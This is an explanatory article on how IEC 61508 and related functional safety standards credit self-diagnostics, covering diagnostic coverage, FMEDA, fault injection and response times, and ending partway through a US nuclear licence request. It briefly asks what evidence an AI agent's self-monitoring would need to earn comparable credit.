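# Credit for self-diagnostics in functional safety standards such as IEC 61508, and what an AI agent's self-monitoring would need to earn it

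## How safety standards rate equipment, and where self-checks come in

Functional safety deals with equipment that must act when danger arises, such as the sensor, computer and valve that shut down a reactor when its pressure climbs, or the interlock that halts a machine when someone opens its guard. This equipment can break, and the fault often goes unnoticed because much of the equipment rarely has to act. Engineers therefore build in self-checks, which are automatic tests that look for faults while the equipment operates. International standards give credit for these tests. A safety controller that tests its own memory may carry a stronger safety claim than an otherwise identical one that does not, provided its maker can show how much the test catches and what happens after it finds a fault.

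AI agents are programs built on an AI model that carry out tasks by taking actions in other software or equipment. An agent may stop, or ask a person, when it is unsure. Could its developer claim credit for that, as the controller's maker does for the memory test? The answer depends on the terms on which the controller gets its credit. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets out those terms in general form.

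### The standard and its relatives

Until the 1980s, safety systems ran on electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they were suitable for safety work. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, lists their reasons: software was harder to verify than wiring, its faults could stay hidden until a rare condition triggered them, and later changes could introduce new faults. One argument in the controllers' favor was that digital equipment could report its own faults. The first edition of IEC 61508, published in the late 1990s, set out how programmable equipment could be used in safety systems.

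IEC 61508 has seven parts. Anyone who claims to comply must follow the first four. Part 1 covers the whole life of a safety system, from risk analysis to decommissioning, Part 2 covers hardware, Part 3 covers software, and Part 4 gives definitions. Parts 5 to 7 contain guidance and worked methods, which engineers may replace with others. Manufacturers use IEC 61508 directly, and independent firms such as Exida and the German TÜV companies certify their products against it. Most other users encounter it through a sector standard. Process plants follow IEC 61511, and machine builders choose between IEC 62061 and the older ISO 13849. Carmakers use ISO 26262, and European railways use EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129.

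Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, reports that some engineers worry the process industries had too much influence on the parent standard. The concern is fair for any use very different from a chemical plant, because its hazards may be harder to name in advance and shutting down may not be safe.

### Safety functions and their levels

A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specific hazard threatens. For example, to protect a vessel that holds oil and gas from excess pressure, a transmitter must measure the pressure, a controller must recognize from the signal that it has passed a set limit, and a valve must close to cut the flow.

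Each stage contains one or more channels, and each channel contains one or more elements. An element is a component or group of components, and a channel is a set of elements that can perform the stage's part of the safety function alone. *Concepts and Requirements*, a summary of a chapter in Marvin Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems, gives the example of a shutdown valve, a channel that typically has two elements: the valve and the small pilot valve that operates it. Designers often install several channels in the same stage. If a stage has three transmitters and the controller acts when any two report high pressure, the stage survives the loss of one. A stage with three valves in a row on the same pipe, any of which can stop the flow, survives the loss of two.

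The safety integrity level (SIL) grades how reliably a safety function must work, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. It applies to the function, so a "SIL 3 controller" is shorthand for a controller fit for use in a SIL 3 function. Each level has a numerical range. For functions that the plant calls on no more than once a year, the measure is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that the function does not work when needed. For functions in more frequent or continuous use, the measure is dangerous failures per hour.

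| Level | Probability of failure on demand (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A function with a PFD of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band, fails about once in 200 demands. If a demand comes once a year, the event the function is meant to prevent will happen about once in 200 years. Each higher level cuts that frequency by a factor of ten. Lundteigen notes that some industries exclude SIL 4 because they think it unrealistic to build and run anything that reliable, while many railway signalling functions depend on it.

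The bands rest on IEC 61508's definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, which assumes that risk never falls to zero. Ladkin finds this definition weak. When he wrote, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads and society seemed to accept it, so the roads were safe by the standard's definition. The definition also means that a self-check can be worth something without catching every fault, as long as it helps bring the remaining risk below a target set beforehand in the risk analysis.

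### How failures are sorted

Engineers working to the standard sort failures by cause and by effect, and a self-check gets its credit only for some of them.

A failure is either random or systematic, depending on its cause. A random failure comes from physical degradation, such as a part aging or giving way under stress. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail this way, but engineers can estimate a failure rate across many such parts. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, installation or use, and it recurs whenever its conditions recur. According to Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems*, it can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or the like. Software faults are systematic because programs do not wear out. Replacing a dead memory chip with an identical new one repairs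 a random failure, but replacing a faulty program with another copy leaves the fault in place.

For random hardware failures, engineers calculate a probability and compare it with the band. For systematic failures, the standard prescribes working methods that become more demanding as the level rises. Organised project management, for instance, is mandatory at every level, but its required effectiveness rises from "low" for SIL 1 and SIL 2 to "medium" for SIL 3 and "high" for SIL 4. The aim is to make the contribution of design mistakes negligible. A separate grade from 1 to 4, called systematic capability, expresses how much confidence an element's development justifies. Lundteigen says a SIL involves more than a PFD figure, partly because the figure leaves out some failures, such as systematic ones, and partly because it rests on uncertain data and on assumptions about how well the tests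 and self-checks work.

By effect, a failure is safe or dangerous. A dangerous failure can leave the safety function unable to act. A safe failure cannot; often it triggers the function for no reason, and the plant shuts down and loses production. Dangerous failures then divide again:

- Dangerous detected failures are those that the self-checks reveal. A pressure transmitter freezes at a normal reading, and the controller notices that it disagrees with its neighbours.
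- Dangerous undetected failures are those that the self-checks miss. The same transmitter freezes, nothing compares it with anything, and the reading looks fine until the pressure rises.

In the name of the last group, "undetected" means undetected by the self-checks. People still find many of these failures later, when they test the equipment by hand.

### Self-checks and proof tests

That later examination is the proof test. Technicians usually carry it out by hand at fixed intervals, commonly a year or more apart. It reveals faults that have accumulated undetected, so that technicians can restore the system to its designed condition.

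A self-check (the standards call it a diagnostic test) is automatic and built in, and it raises an alarm at the equipment and in the control room. Rausand describes two basic techniques. A reference check compares a measurement from a single circuit, such as a voltage, a temperature or the timing of a signal, with its expected value. A comparison check compares data from two or more units and treats a difference as a sign that one has failed. Both techniques detect only some failures. For example, a controller can pass its memory check while the valve it operates has rusted in place.

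Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that self-checks detect. It excludes anything found by proof tests, so an owner cannot count a yearly inspection toward it, however thorough.

### Where a self-check earns credit

Suppose a single controller suffers dangerous random failures at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one every 57 years, and safe failures at the same rate. Technicians proof-test it once a year (every 8,760 hours) and leave it as good as new.

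*Concepts and Requirements* gives the PFD as an average over the time between proof tests, which has length τ:

PFD = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ PFD(t) dt

Just after a test, the chance of a hidden fault is zero. It then grows to about λ_DU × t after time t, where λ_DU is the rate of dangerous undetected failures. The average chance over the interval τ between tests is therefore about λ_DU × τ / 2.

**A lower computed failure probability.** Without self-checks, every dangerous failure is undetected, and the PFD comes to 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0088. That is in the SIL 2 band. Now add self-checks that reveal 90% of the dangerous failures. The undetected rate falls to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and the PFD to about 0.00088, in the SIL 3 band, if one neglects the short time during which a detected fault awaits repair. The controller breaks down as often as before. What has changed is how long its faults stay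 hidden. (The transmitter and the valve add their own probabilities, and the band applies to the total.)

**Self-checks can raise the SIL permitted for a given architecture.** To guard against optimistic failure data, the standard also limits the SIL that a design may claim, regardless of its PFD. One of the two routes for setting this limit uses the safe failure fraction, the share of all failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected. In the example, the self-checks raise this fraction from 50% to 95%. For complex equipment such as a controller, that moves a single-channel design from no permitted SIL to a maximum of SIL 2, still below the SIL 3 that its PFD alone would suggest.

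**Fewer manual tests.** The owner may instead use the improvement to test less often. With the self-checks in place, the proof-test interval could on paper grow from one year to ten before the PFD returned to 0.0088. Proof tests cost money and may require a shutdown, so this form of credit is attractive to plant owners and gives them a direct interest in the coverage figure.

All three gains depend on the 90% and on a response to the alarm. Lundteigen stresses that a detected dangerous failure counts towards the safe failure fraction only if someone resolves it quickly relative to the time available to deal with a hazardous event, or if it forces the equipment into its safe state.

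### What self-monitoring means for an AI agent

An AI agent's self-monitoring consists of its own checks on its conduct: noticing an error or its own uncertainty, stopping, asking a person, and reporting what it did. An agent with access to a company's files might stop before deleting one because the instruction is ambiguous, or tell its user that it changed the wrong record. Monitoring by a second program or a human supervisor is not self-monitoring, even though it may serve the same purpose.

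An agent that stops resembles a controller moving to a safe state, and an agent that asks the user a question resembles a controller raising an alarm. But the credit in the worked example came from detecting random hardware failures, whose rate engineers can estimate. When an agent misreads an instruction, no part has worn out. The mistake is much closer to a systematic failure, which the standard leaves out of that calculation. On Lundteigen's reading, the 2010 edition also does not permit AI in safety functions, so a developer could not simply apply for a certificate. The comparison is therefore about what evidence a claim for self-monitoring credit ought to need in principle.

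### Which edition applies

The SIL bands, failure classes and forms of credit described above come from the second edition of IEC 61508, which IEC (2010) published on 30 April of that year. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a page from an industry group that nominates members to the responsible British committee, gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition. National committees received a draft of its Part 4 for voting in February 2025, and voting on the final drafts of Parts 1 and 2 closed on 13 November 2026. A standards catalogue still listed both parts as in development days later.

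Several of the changes concern self-checks. For Part 2, IEC (2026) lists new requirements on diagnostic functions and on common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several channels at once. For Part 1, it lists requirements on the independence of the people who carry out safety assurance, a clearer line between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability an element has achieved, and a clarification of how the scope treats artificial intelligence. Until the new edition appears, manufacturers and certifiers continue to use the 2010 edition.

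## Diagnostic coverage: what share of dangerous failures a self-check may claim

The controller in the earlier example gained a SIL band on paper because its self-checks revealed 90% of its dangerous failures. That percentage is its diagnostic coverage (DC). A manufacturer calculates DC part by part, within limits the standard sets for each kind of self-check, and can support the figure by breaking the equipment on purpose.

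### The ratio

Written as a formula, diagnostic coverage is:

DC = λ_DD / λ_D = λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU)

Here λ_DD is the rate of dangerous detected failures, λ_DU is the rate of dangerous undetected failures, and λ_D is their sum, which excludes safe failures.

Take an element that suffers 1,000 failures per billion hours, or about one every 114 years. Half of these failures are safe and half are dangerous. Its coverage determines how many of the 500 dangerous failures stay hidden:

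| Diagnostic coverage | Dangerous detected (per billion hours) | Dangerous undetected (per billion hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 |
| 60% | 300 | 200 |
| 90% | 450 | 50 |
| 99% | 495 | 5 |

The step from 90% to 99% looks small, but it removes nine-tenths of the failures that were still hidden.

IEC 61508 counts only failures detected by automatic tests towards diagnostic coverage. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009), a handbook for a method common in the Norwegian petroleum industry, also counts failures that staff happen to notice between proof tests, such as when a control room operator sees that a transmitter has frozen. It notes that this effect depends on the site and is more limited on an unmanned or subsea installation. The same transmitter can therefore have two coverage figures, and anyone comparing products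 has to know which definition each manufacturer used.

### Deriving the figure part by part

The usual method is a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). It adds self-checks to an older method that traces how each part can fail and what happens when it does. The analyst takes these steps:

1. List the parts of the element.
2. List the ways in which each part can fail. A switch, for example, may fail open or closed.
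3. Mark each failure mode as safe or dangerous, according to its effect on the safety function.
4. Mark the modes that a self-check detects. If it catches a mode only some of the time, estimate the share.
5. Assign a failure rate to each mode, add up the dangerous detected rates, and divide by the total dangerous rate.

IEC (2010) provides a worked example of the calculation in Part 6 of the standard. A much smaller one is enough to show the principle. Suppose the element with 1,000 failures per billion hours is a controller that holds a shutdown valve open by supplying current to it. When the current stops, the valve closes, which is the safe state. The controller has three parts, with invented failure rates:

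| Part and failure mode | Rate (per billion hours) | Effect | Share detected | Dangerous detected | Dangerous undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory: fault halts the program and cuts the current | 100 | Safe | | | |
| Working memory: fault corrupts the pressure limit | 200 | Dangerous | 99% | 198 | 2 |
| Processor: stops and cuts the current | 160 | Safe | | | |
| Processor: hangs or miscalculates with the current on | 240 | Dangerous | 90% | 216 | 24 |
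| Output switch: fails open, so the current stops | 240 | Safe | | | |
| Output switch: fails closed, so the current continues | 60 | Dangerous | 60% | 36 | 24 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 safe, 500 dangerous | 90% | 450 | 50 |

A plain average of the three percentages would be 83%. The weighted figure is higher because the output switch, which has the weakest self-check, seldom fails dangerously. If the switch and the memory swapped dangerous failure rates, coverage would fall to 79% with the same self-checks. An engineer therefore cannot apply one product's coverage figure to another product just because both use the same tests.

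The total can also hide a part with low coverage. The switch accounts for 12% of the dangerous failures but almost half of the undetected ones. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 limits this problem for one architecture, a single channel with separate test equipment. *SISTEMA 3.0*, a guide to calculation software from the German occupational safety institute IFA, explains that the standard's 2023 edition requires at least 60% coverage for each of the channel's input, logic and output.

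Whether a failure is dangerous depends on the application. Hauge and colleagues give the example of a valve actuator that loses its hydraulic supply. The failure is dangerous if the valve needs hydraulic pressure to reach its safe position, but safe if the valve moves there by itself when the pressure disappears. So a manufacturer's analysis is valid only for the kind of use the manufacturer assumed.

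The analysis also allows optimistic estimates. Changing the processor's share in the table from 90% to 99% would cut the undetected rate from 50 to about 28, with no change to the hardware. Hauge and colleagues describe exaggerated claims by manufacturers as a growing problem since IEC 61508 came into use. They write that predictions that assume nearly perfect operating conditions often give failure rates at least ten times lower than plants have experienced. They name overestimated coverage as one possible cause, along with wrongly classified failures and the omission of systematic failures. Their comparison does not separate these causes, so it does not show how much the coverage figures are inflated.

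### The faults that a claim must take into account

A coverage percentage means little until the analyst has settled which faults can happen. An analyst who considers only memory bits stuck at 0 or 1 can truthfully report that a simple test finds all of them. Leaving out faults that the test would miss raises the percentage, because it shrinks the total without changing the number detected.

IEC 61508 deals with this by prescribing the faults that the analyst must assume. In the final draft of Part 2's first edition, IEC (1999) lists them for each type of component at three levels of claim: low (60%), medium (90%) and high (99%). Three of the entries, slightly simplified, are:

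| Component | Faults to assume for 60% | Faults to assume for 90% | Faults to assume for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Signal stuck at one value | Stuck, disconnected or short-circuited signals; drift; oscillation | The same as for 90% |
| Working memory | Stuck data or address lines | Stuck, disconnected or short-circuited lines; soft errors in larger memory chips | The faults for 90%, plus interference between cells and missing, wrong or multiple addressing |
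| Execution of instructions in a processor | Wrong decoding or no execution | Wrong decoding or wrong execution | No definite failure assumption |

A soft error is a change in a stored bit that leaves the memory cell itself undamaged.

A sensor self-check that recognises a frozen reading but not a slow drift can support a claim of 60%, the first column. To claim 90%, the second column, the manufacturer must also deal with drift, since a pressure sensor that drifts low can be as dangerous as one that has frozen.

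The last entry for the processor, "no definite failure assumption", most plausibly means that the analyst may not limit the analysis to particular ways execution can go wrong. The manufacturer then has no list of failures to work through and needs a self-check that can recognise a wrong result whatever caused it.

These entries come from the first edition, and manufacturers must use the current ones in the 2010 edition. The draft third edition of Part 2, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the same overall scheme, with a table of faults to assume followed by tables of techniques for each type of component. These tables cover random hardware failures, not mistakes in software.

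### Ceilings for each technique

The tables of techniques set the highest coverage that IEC considers achievable with each self-check, again at 60%, 90% or 99%. According to the notes below the tables, these ceilings do not replace the calculation. A manufacturer who installs a technique rated at 99% may claim up to that figure, but must still show what the self-check achieves in that particular circuit.

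| Self-check | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 90% | Ceiling of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog timer, for the running of the program | Upper time limit only | Upper and lower time limits | Timing combined with a check on the order of steps |
| Test of working memory | "Checkerboard" or "march" | "Walkpath" | "Galpat" or "Abraham" |
| Check of program memory | Modified checksum | 8-bit signature | 16-bit signature |
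| Comparison of two processors | | | Comparison by hardware or software |

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), India's adoption of the first edition of IEC 61508 Part 7, describes how diagnostic techniques work.

A watchdog is a timer outside the processor that the program has to reset at certain points. If a reset doesn't come in time, the watchdog triggers emergency action, such as cutting the current to the valve. This catches a processor that has stopped or got stuck in a loop. The watchdog needs its own clock because a timer that shared the processor's clock would slow down with it and fail to detect the slowdown.

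A watchdog with only an upper time limit won't detect a program that skips half its steps and finishes early. Adding a lower limit catches that failure, and checking the order of steps catches a program that finishes on time but runs them in the wrong order. No watchdog will detect a program that runs every step on schedule but calculates the wrong pressure. If the programmer puts the reset in a routine that runs independently of the main program, that routine may keep resetting the watchdog after the main program has hung.

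Memory tests write known values to the cells and read them back. In the march test, the processor fills the memory with identical bits, then checks and inverts each cell in ascending order and again in descending order. It then repeats the procedure from the opposite starting value. This mainly finds stuck cells. The walkpath test also checks for cells that disturb one another. The processor inverts a single cell, reads all the others to see whether any has changed, restores the first cell and moves on to the next.

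Such thorough tests take time. Each of the two runs of the walkpath test needs about n² readings for a memory of n cells, so a memory of one million cells needs about two trillion readings. The galpat test needs even more because it rereads the inverted cell after reading each of the other cells. The Abraham test detects a larger share of faults than galpat with about 30 operations per cell, or 30 million for the same memory. A controller can also run the Abraham test during operation, one section of memory at a time.

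These tests check whether a memory cell works, not whether it holds the right data. Suppose a soft error changes the stored pressure limit. The processor saves the wrong limit, tests the cell, finds no fault and puts the wrong limit back. Error-correcting codes can catch such errors because they store extra bits with each word, which the controller checks every time it reads the word. These codes also have a maximum claimable coverage of 99%.

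Checksums protect memory that should never change, such as the program itself. The manufacturer calculates a value from the entire contents and stores it, and the controller later repeats the calculation and compares the results. A signature is a stronger version, in which the controller treats the contents as one long polynomial, divides it by a fixed one and keeps the remainder. An arbitrary corruption has about one chance in 256 of leaving an 8-bit remainder unchanged, and one in 65,536 for a 16-bit remainder. The Bureau of Indian Standards gives matching detection rates of 99.6% and 99.998% of all possible bit failures, compared with about 50% for the modified checksum.

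None of these detection rates matches the maximum coverage that the check may claim. The 8-bit signature catches 99.6% of possible bit failures but may claim only 90% coverage, while the modified checksum catches about 50% and may claim 60%. The detection rates treat every pattern of wrong bits as equally likely, whereas coverage weights failures by how often they occur. The modified checksum catches every error that affects an odd number of bits, including every single-bit error, and these may well make up more than half of the errors in real equipment. A checksum only checks whether the program has changed since the manufacturer calculated the stored value, so it cannot reveal a mistake that was already in the program.

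In processor comparison, two processors exchange their final results, intermediate results and test data. Each checks the other's values against its own and reports any difference. A separate hardware comparator can make the comparison instead. A wrong result shows up as long as the other processor is right, so the designer does not have to foresee how a processor might fail. This makes comparison suitable for processor faults that cannot be definitively listed.

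Comparing two processors fails to detect a fault when both are wrong in the same way, for instance because they run the same faulty program. When their results differ, the comparison doesn't show which processor is at fault, so the controller usually has to go to its safe state. With three processors, a majority vote can override the faulty one and the equipment can keep running.

Two pressure transmitters on a vessel at steady pressure agree with each other even if one of them froze last week, so comparing them does not reveal the fault. For comparisons of inputs, IEC therefore permits the 99% ceiling only if the data changes within the interval between self-checks. The problem is worse for self-checks that only watch how the equipment behaves in normal operation, because a valve that has not moved for a year gives them nothing to observe. Their ceiling is 90% for equipment in frequent or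 continuous use and 60% for equipment that seldom has to act, and a note adds that coverage is generally low or none for emergency shutdown systems.

Committees set these ceilings by judgement and revise them. The 2006 edition of ISO 13849-1 assigned 90% coverage to a technique that monitors one drive element in a duplicated shutdown path. According to IFA, the next revision removed that technique. IFA's software now offers only the techniques in the current standard, and an engineer who relies on another must enter the coverage value directly and document the reasons. A machine designed under the old edition may therefore lose the basis for its coverage figure even though nobody has altered the machine.

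### Testing with deliberate faults

Both the analysis and the ceilings are worked out on paper. Fault injection, which Part 7 lists as fault insertion testing, tests the equipment itself. Engineers create a fault, for example by disconnecting a wire, holding a signal at a fixed voltage or changing a bit in memory, and see whether the self-check responds.

The simplest use of fault injection is to test the failure modes that the analyst marked as detected in the FMEDA. If the diagnostic misses one, the entry is wrong. Fault injection can also support the coverage figure statistically, but then the number of injected faults matters.

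Suppose engineers inject n faults, each drawn at random from the dangerous faults that the element can suffer, and the self-check catches every one. If its true coverage were c, the probability of this result would be c × c × c and so on, n times over, or cⁿ. To claim a certain DC with 95% confidence, the engineers need enough faults that a self-check with coverage no better than DC would have at most a 5% chance of catching them all:

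DCⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln DC, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln DC

For 90%, this is −2.996 / −0.105, or 28.4, so the engineers need 29 faults. The last column below shows how many they need if the test plan allows one miss.

| Coverage claimed | Faults needed, all caught | Faults needed, one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 |
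| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

For high coverage, the number in the middle column is about 3 divided by the undetected share, so cutting that share tenfold requires about ten times as many injected faults.

A self-check can have more than the 90% coverage it claims and still fail such a test. With a true coverage of 95%, it has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 faults. Even at 99%, it would fail about one test in four. A manufacturer can improve the odds with a larger test that tolerates some misses, but has to choose the number of faults before the test begins. Adding more faults after a miss until the result looks good would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

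The formula also assumes that the injected faults are drawn at random, with each fault as likely to enter the test as it is to occur in service. In the example controller, 40% of the dangerous failures arise in the memory, 48% in the processor and 12% in the output switch, so 100 injected faults should include about 40 memory faults, 48 processor faults and 12 output switch faults. Engineers may be tempted to inject whichever faults are easiest to create. Software can flip a memory bit in an instant, while a fault inside a processor is much harder to produce.

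Suppose they inject 299 faults into the memory alone and the self-checks catch them all. The formula gives a coverage of at least 99%, but only for the memory. The test does not measure how many of the 300 dangerous failures per billion hours in the other two parts the self-checks would catch. If they missed all of those, the controller's true coverage could not exceed 200 out of 500, or 40%.

A sample can be unrepresentative in other ways. Repeating one fault 299 times tests only that fault. Including safe faults raises the count but doesn't test coverage, which concerns only dangerous faults. If the engineers improve the self-check after a miss and then repeat the test with the same faults, the second result shows mainly that the repair worked. The faults must also match the level of the claim. A sensor test that uses only frozen signals can support a claim of 60% but not 90%, however many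 signals the engineers freeze, because a 90% claim must also cover drift and oscillation.

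## From detection to safe state: speed, response and periodic testing

*Concepts and Requirements* explains that a hazardous event follows when a demand arrives while the safety function has a dangerous fault, even if a self-check has detected the fault. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 therefore makes credit for a self-check depend on time limits and a required reaction, both of which vary with how often the function has to act.

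### How fast a self-check has to be

Process safety time is the time available to bring a process to a safe state before the hazard causes harm. It depends on the process, not on the safety equipment. A small vessel may reach bursting pressure within seconds, while a large tank may take hours to overflow.

Suppose a controller limits a motor's speed, and a fault in the controller would let the motor reach a dangerous speed in 500 milliseconds. A self-check runs every 200 milliseconds, and the brake needs 150 milliseconds to bring the motor under control. In the worst case, the fault occurs just after a check, so detection takes 200 milliseconds and braking takes another 150. The total of 350 milliseconds is within the limit. If the check ran every 400 milliseconds, the total would be 550 and the brake would act too late. Diagnostic coverage would be the same in both cases, because the check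 would find the same faults.

Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, when a single channel performs a function in frequent or continuous use, its manufacturer may count a self-check only if the test interval plus the time needed to reach the safe state is less than the process safety time. If the function acts on demand, the manufacturer may instead show that the self-check runs at least 100 times as often as demands arrive. To qualify this way, an interlock on a guard that workers open ten times an hour, or once every 360 seconds, would need a self-check at least every 3.6 seconds.

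The factor of 100 makes it unlikely that a demand arrives before the self-check finds the fault. A fault goes undetected for half a test interval on average, and with 100 intervals between demands, the chance of a demand during that time is about 1 in 200. For comparison, a self-check with 99% coverage misses 1 dangerous failure in 100 altogether. This holds only if faults and demands are unrelated. If a power surge damages the controller and sends the machine out of control at the same moment, the demand arrives together with the fault. The 100-times rule does not apply to functions in continuous use, because they have no separate demands to count and a dangerous failure leads to a hazardous event almost at once.

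Thorough tests are often too slow for these limits. On a processor that makes 100 million readings a second, the walkpath test of a million memory cells would take more than five hours. The Abraham test would take 0.3 seconds, or 30 seconds if it could use only 1% of the processor's time. Neither test would then be fast enough for the motor. The motor's designer may gain more from error-correcting codes or processor comparison, which need no separate test run.

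The limit is looser for functions that rarely act. If a shutdown valve is needed at most once a year, a fault that lasts a few hours seldom coincides with a demand. For these functions, and for subsystems in which another channel can take over, the test interval plus the repair time must not exceed the restoration time assumed in the probability calculation.

### What has to happen after detection

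IEC 61508 also prescribes the reaction to a dangerous fault, however it comes to light. In the 2010 edition, the options depend on whether the subsystem can bear the fault and still do its job:

| Subsystem | Required reaction to a dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| Single channel, frequent or continuous use | Bring the equipment to its safe state |
| Single channel, rare use | Bring the equipment to its safe state, or repair the fault within the assumed repair time while other measures keep the plant equally safe |
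| Subsystem that can bear at least one fault | Bring the equipment to its safe state, or isolate the faulty part and repair it within the assumed repair time |

If technicians miss the repair deadline, the equipment has to go to its safe state after all.

The owner of a single-channel system that rarely acts may keep the plant running during a repair, but only if temporary measures provide as much safety as the working function did. Lundteigen adds that someone has to monitor those measures until the function is back in service. For a pressure vessel, the owner might lower the operating pressure or station an operator beside a manual valve. But an operator can hardly match a SIL 3 function, which fails less than once in 1,000 demands, so the owner may still have to shut the plant down.

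### The failure probability of a single channel

The earlier PFD calculation left out the time during which a detected fault awaits repair. With that time included, the average probability of failure on demand for a single channel is approximately:

PFD ≈ λ_DU × τ/2 + λ_DD × r

The first term comes from the earlier calculation. In the second, λ_DD is the rate of dangerous detected failures and r is the average time from when a detected fault occurs until it is repaired.

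The element with 500 dangerous failures per billion hours, proof-tested once a year, gives these results:

| Coverage | Time from fault to repair | Contribution of undetected faults | Contribution of detected faults | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.00219 | 0 | 0.0022 |
| 90% | 8 hours | 0.000219 | 0.000004 | 0.00022 |
| 90% | 3 days | 0.000219 | 0.000032 | 0.00025 |
| 90% | 30 days | 0.000219 | 0.000324 | 0.00054 |

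The self-checks cut the PFD from about 2.2 in 1,000 to about 2.2 in 10,000 if repairs take a working day. Almost all of the remaining PFD then comes from faults that the self-checks miss, so faster repairs would reduce it very little. If a spare part takes a month to arrive, detected faults contribute more than hidden ones. If staff ignore the alarm until the next yearly test, r grows to half a year and the PFD returns to about 2.2 in 1,000, the same as without self-checks.

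The repair time includes the wait for the next self-check. A daily check adds 12 hours on average, which raises the element's PFD by only about 0.000005, but it would be useless for the motor.

If the equipment shuts the plant down as soon as it detects a fault, the contribution from detected faults almost disappears, because the hazard is gone during the repair. If the plant keeps running, people know that the protection is missing and can take precautions, which they cannot do for a hidden fault. Hauge and colleagues measure this known downtime separately from the PFD. Combining the two would hide how much of the risk staff know about.

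The formula also assumes that a proof test finds every fault the self-checks missed. Suppose it finds only 90% of them, and the rest stay in the element until it is replaced after 20 years. The faults that the yearly test finds then contribute 0.000197 to the PFD. The faults it misses occur at a rate of only 5 per billion hours, but they stay hidden for ten years on average and contribute 0.000438. With eight-hour repairs included, the total is about 0.00064, nearly three times the figure in the table. Even if a manufacturer raises the coverage of the self-checks, the PFD can therefore be higher than calculated when the proof test is incomplete, for example when technicians test a valve's electronics every year but never move the valve.

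### The cost of false alarms

Self-checks also increase the number of shutdowns. If every safe failure of the example element stops the plant, the element causes a shutdown about once in 228 years. If every detected dangerous failure stops the plant too, this rises to about once in 120 years. A plant with 200 such elements would go from about 0.9 shutdowns a year to 1.7. The extra shutdowns are justified because each one reveals protection that had failed.

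A false alarm reports a fault that does not exist. It can happen when electrical noise corrupts a single reading, or when two healthy sensors briefly disagree because one responds faster. Suppose a self-check runs every minute and gives a false alarm once in a million runs. It runs 525,600 times a year, so it raises a false alarm about once every two years. The element has a detectable dangerous failure only about once in 254 years, so staff would see roughly 130 false alarms for each real one.

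Each false alarm leads to lost production or a technician's visit, and staff soon learn that the alarm is usually false. They may widen its limits, silence it or switch the self-check off. The element's real PFD then drifts back towards 2.2 in 1,000, while the safety file still gives 2.2 in 10,000. Diagnostic coverage doesn't reveal this problem because it counts only the real failures that a self-check detects, so a self-check that raised an alarm on every run would have 100% coverage.

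A common remedy for false alarms is to require two bad results in a row. If the errors are independent, false alarms become about a million times rarer and detection takes one more minute. Noise that lasts longer than a minute still causes false alarms. The extra minute hardly matters for the shutdown valve, but a second check on the motor would bring the total to 550 milliseconds, so the designer would have to run the checks faster or give up the credit. Majority voting among several channels is another option.

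### When self-checks replace manual tests: US nuclear plants

Self-checks reduce the danger between proof tests. In the United States, nuclear companies have also asked to use them in place of some manual tests.

A US reactor's licence comes with technical specifications, which list the tests the owner must perform on safety equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls these surveillance tests. *Guidance on Self-Test and Surveillance Test Provisions* (2016), also known as Branch Technical Position 7-17, gives the NRC's position on automating them. It is guidance for the agency's reviewers, not a regulation, but applicants must identify where their designs depart from it.

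According to the guidance, self-tests work best on random hardware failures. If an owner wants automatic tests to count as surveillance tests, plant staff should be able to confirm during operation that those tests are running, and to test the test equipment. The automatic test should meet the same requirements as the manual one, including its interval, and staff should keep doing by hand any checks it omits. When the automatic test finds a failed component, either the system or the operators should be able to compensate. The NRC also wants the improvement in detection to outweigh any failures that the self-test feature introduces, which a coverage percentage does not include.

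#### The request for Vogtle

Vogtle 3 and 4 are two reactors in Georgia. Their protection system shuts down the reactor and starts emergency equipment when measurements pass set limits. It has four separate divisions and uses Common Q, a platform of programmable controllers from the reactor supplier Westinghouse. In March 2019, Southern Nuclear's *Request for License Amendment Regarding Protection and Safety Monitoring System Surveillance Requirement* (2019) proposed removing four kinds of manual test from the technical specifications:

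- channel checks, in which staff compare readings of the same quantity from different channels;
- channel operational tests, in which they inject a signal as close to the sensor as practicable and verify the alarms and trip limits;
- actuation logic tests, in which they apply combinations of inputs and verify the output;
- actuation logic output tests, which cover the last stretch of electronics before the valves and other devices.

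The company also wanted to change how it showed that the digital equipment responds quickly enough.

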